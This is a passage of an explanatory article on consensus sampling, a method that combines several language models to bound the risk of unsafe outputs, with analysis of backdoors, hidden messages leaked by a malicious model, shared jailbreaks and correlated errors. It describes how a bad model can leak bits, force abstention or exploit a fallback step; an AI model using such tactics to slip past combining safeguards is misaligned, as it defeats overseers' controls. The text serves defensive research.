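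2. Compute the probability of y under every model. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all n.
3. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio, which is never above one. Otherwise go back to step 1.
4. After R failures, abstain, which means giving no answer.

With s = 1, the outputs that pass follow the minimum rule. One safe model is then enough for the guarantee, but one bad model can make the program always abstain by assigning zero probability to all ordinary outputs.

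### The bound and what it assumes

A model's *risk* is the probability that it gives an unsafe output. The risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for every prompt and every set U of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define U in advance.

The proof is short. In one attempt, the program draws y with a probability equal to the average over all n models, then keeps it with the ratio from step 2. Multiplying the two cancels the average over all models and leaves g(y), the average of the s lowest probabilities of y. Over R attempts, the program therefore returns y with probability at most R · g(y). The s lowest probabilities of y can't add up to more than the probabilities that the s safest models give it. Summing over every y in U gives

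risk of the combination ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models).

The theorem assumes nothing about training data, so it holds whether the models share all their training documents or none. Independence matters only when arguing that s of the models will in fact be safe.

Suppose each of three models has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe on some type of prompt, and the guarantee assumes that at least s = 2 of them are safe. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are unsafe is 3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. If they always fail together, it is 5 percent. Kalai and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that models from different groups or methods are more likely to fail independently. They acknowledge that the assumption of s safe models is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". Splitting the training documents can support that assumption for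 a rare fact, but not for common content.

### One hidden flaw, or knowledge that every model has

Take three models, with s = 2 and R = 3.

| Harm | Risk of each model | Average of the two lowest | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden flaw in one model | 10^−9, 10^−9, 0.5 | 10^−9 | 3 · 10^−9 |
| Harmful knowledge in all three | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

In the first case, suppose the third model gives one flawed program a probability of 0.5, and all three models spread the rest of their probability over ordinary outputs in the same proportions. Sampling from a model picked at random would produce the flawed program one time in six. Consensus sampling produces it with a probability of about 1.3 · 10^−9 and abstains one time in 64.

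In the second case the bound is useless, because no probability can exceed one. Suppose the prompt has only two possible outputs, a harmful answer and a refusal. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.35 for the harmful answer and 0.55 for the refusal, so the program accepts 90 percent of its draws. It gives the harmful answer 39 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a model picked at random. With R = 1 the bound falls to 0.35, but only because the program abstains 10 percent of the time.

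The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If each of the three models gives a probability of 0.5 to a different flawed program, and almost none to the other two programs, the bound is 1.5. Yet the combined model will almost never return any of these programs, because two of the three models give each one almost no probability. The method fails when at least two of the three models give a high probability to the same unsafe output.

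### Which harms belong to one model

A backdoor is a hidden trigger in the prompt that makes a model misbehave, and a planted backdoor is usually in only one model. With three models and s = 2, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of them. That is hard for an insider at one company, but it could be easier for someone who plants it in public web text that several companies collect.

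Hidden messages are a similar case. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of that source's pictures. Consensus sampling never returned any of them, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent at R = 1 to 10 percent at R = 3 and zero at R = 4. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. The researchers call the experiment a sanity check, and it does not test whether separately trained models would agree enough.

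They also prove that a bad model can leak at most log2(R + 1) bits per prompt, which is two bits when R = 3. The program behaves as if it drew R outputs from the safe models and the bad models could only choose one of them or force it to abstain, which gives them R + 1 choices. As with the copyright guarantees, leaks can add up over repeated prompts.

Very short messages get through because safe models produce them by chance. In another experiment, the safe sources generated strings of 64 random bits, and the bad source fixed some of the bits to spell a secret. A one-bit secret appears in about half of all safe strings, so combining the models does little to suppress it. A 16-bit secret appears in about one in 65,000 strings from the uniform safe source.

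Other harms are common to many models. Instructions for making a poison are one example, if hundreds of independent documents contain them. Insecure coding habits spread through tutorials and old code. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models from different companies. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to help more against backdoors than against jailbreaks. When Adam Kalai presented the work in November 2025, he suggested that a jailbreak might have a 5 percent chance of working on models of that time, and said that a guarantee of ten times that is not very useful.

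### How often different models make the same mistake

Wrong answers can show whether models from different companies fail together, though they are not necessarily unsafe. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33 percent. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing the members of a combined model with better ones may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

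The effect can be stronger in a narrow field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

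Some of this agreement arises because a misleading question draws many models to the same wrong option. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models made the same mistake on each question. They tested all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Their score ranges up to one, and is zero if two models share no more errors than expected. They also estimated how similar two models are by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their writing together. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore halve the excess shared errors, but some would remain.

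However, comparing models in pairs is not enough to choose s. Suppose each of three models fails on half of all prompts, and the failures of any two are independent. The share of prompts on which at least two models fail can still vary. It is one half if all three models' failures are mutually independent, three quarters if the number of models that fail on a prompt is always even, and one quarter if that number is always odd.

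*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent that Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, so this result matters more for the bound than for what consensus sampling would return.

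Code is closer to the harms that concern Kalai and colleagues. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems in five languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if they failed independently, especially on extreme inputs such as the largest allowed. Taking the majority result of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent. This was only 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

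In a small study, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for the same three scripts and had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, name up to five security weaknesses in each. Of the 17 types it found, nine appeared in code from all three assistants and 14 in code from at least two. Claude Code reached the limit of five for every script, so the full overlap could be larger or smaller. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes shared coding errors to overlapping public training text, shared base models and shared tests, and treats different company names as weak evidence of independence.

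Models also have individual flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) finds that each model it tests has a characteristic pattern of weaknesses. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of Rust code, 55 percent of the invented modules came from more than one model, but 75 percent of the other invented items each came from only one model.

A single type of harm can therefore include some outputs that all models share and others that only some models produce. Coding models sometimes tell users to install software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register malicious software under the invented name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 prompts each and found 2,282 invented names. All five models invented the same 104 names, fewer than 5 percent of the total, but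 these accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42 percent. A rule that requires agreement among models could remove most of the invented names but leave many of those that users are most likely to see.

### The need for overlap

The agreement that lets harmful knowledge through also makes the method usable, because the program abstains less often when the models agree. Let Z now be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which equals the overlap when s = 1. The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Kalai and colleagues prove that if more than half of the models are safe, the others cannot reduce Z below the safe models' overlap divided by s.

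With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, Z is at least 0.1. The developer needs R = 29 to be sure that the combined model abstains less than 5 percent of the time. An R of 29 hardly matters when the risk is 10^−9, but it makes the bound useless when the risk is 5 percent. If the overlap were one in a million, R might have to be about six million, and the bound would then be 0.6 percent even for a risk of 10^−9.

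Answers with similar meanings don't guarantee overlap, because consensus sampling compares exact outputs, as the minimum rule does. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Average similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, ranged from 71 to 82 percent between pairs of different models. Two models from the same company produced the same motto word for word. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that these similarities were compared with those between answers to unrelated requests. Even among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of pairs exceeded the original threshold for strong similarity. The objection leaves open whether models really are so alike.

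Where overlap is high, the method cannot distinguish harmless agreement from harmful agreement because it uses only probabilities, and those for a medicine's formula may be the same as those for a poison's. It also discards good ideas that only one model produces. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone "genius" model could be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that a US standards agency approved and that turned out to contain a backdoor.

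Kalai and colleagues prove that, for given models, no combining rule can reduce either the abstention rate or the worst-case bound without increasing the other. Improving this trade-off therefore requires better models.

They see low overlap as the next research problem to solve. They point to copyright protection, where the strict method of Vyas and colleagues led to the more practical CP-Fuse. But CP-Fuse depends on protected material being separable, and the measurements of shared errors cast doubt on a similar assumption about harms. They also suggest that overlap may shrink more slowly with length than it first appears to. A good model tends to continue the punctuation style a text begins with, so a difference in style might count once instead of at every comma.

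Short, tightly specified answers, such as yes or no, a chemical formula or the name of a person, already have more overlap. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues propose building the models around a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide messages. Their ideas include:

- large models write short hints, and the small model writes the answer;
- large models check whether the small model's answer is valid;
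- the program draws only from the small model's valid answers, such as correct proofs;
- developers train larger models to stay close to the small one.

A developer could also multiply the acceptance ratio by 2^L, as in the smooth variant of CP-k. The program then abstains much less often, but the bound grows by the same factor and a bad model can leak L more bits. With L = 10, the bound for the hidden flaw would rise from 3 · 10^−9 to about 3 · 10^−6, which may still be acceptable.

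These proposals are suited to guarding against hidden messages, which the small model would almost never produce on its own, but they could make shared weaknesses worse. If every model stays close to the same small model, they may all inherit its insecure coding habits, and the program will abstain less often without protecting against those habits.

### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) replaces abstention with a fallback step. Its method, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, keeps every rejected output along with its acceptance probability. After R failures, it takes the s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each of these, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest sum.

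The bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the risk of the fallback step. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. That depends on Z. With Z = 0.001 and R = 9, the program reaches the fallback step 99 percent of the time, and the proof puts no useful limit on ρ.

The fallback step can even favour the bad model. In the example of the hidden flaw, n − s is one, so the step favours the output with the highest probability under any single model. This is the flawed program if each ordinary output has a probability below 0.5. The algorithm reaches the fallback step one time in 64 and then returns the flawed program in 20 of 27 cases, so the overall risk is about 1.2 percent, compared with about one in a billion under ordinary consensus sampling. Raising R to 10 would reduce the risk to about one in ten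 million, but only because the safe models in this example agree perfectly on the ordinary outputs.

The experiments simulated groups of models in which an attacker controlled some members. The results below are for groups in which a minority of the models were unsafe.

| Result | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
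| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |

The paper reports the first row as the "safe rate", which counts every abstention against consensus sampling. The new method's safe rate is four times as high. But it also returns an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often, which is a bad tradeoff if a harmful answer is much worse than no answer. The safe rate also depends only on which model wrote the answer, so if a model in the safe group explained how to make a poison, that would count as a success.

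An extension uses feedback from someone who later finds that an answer was unsafe. The program then stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability for similar prompts. In the simulations, about 90 percent of the models identified this way were unsafe. This could help against a single compromised model, but if every model has learned the same dangerous fact, the others can still supply it after one is removed.
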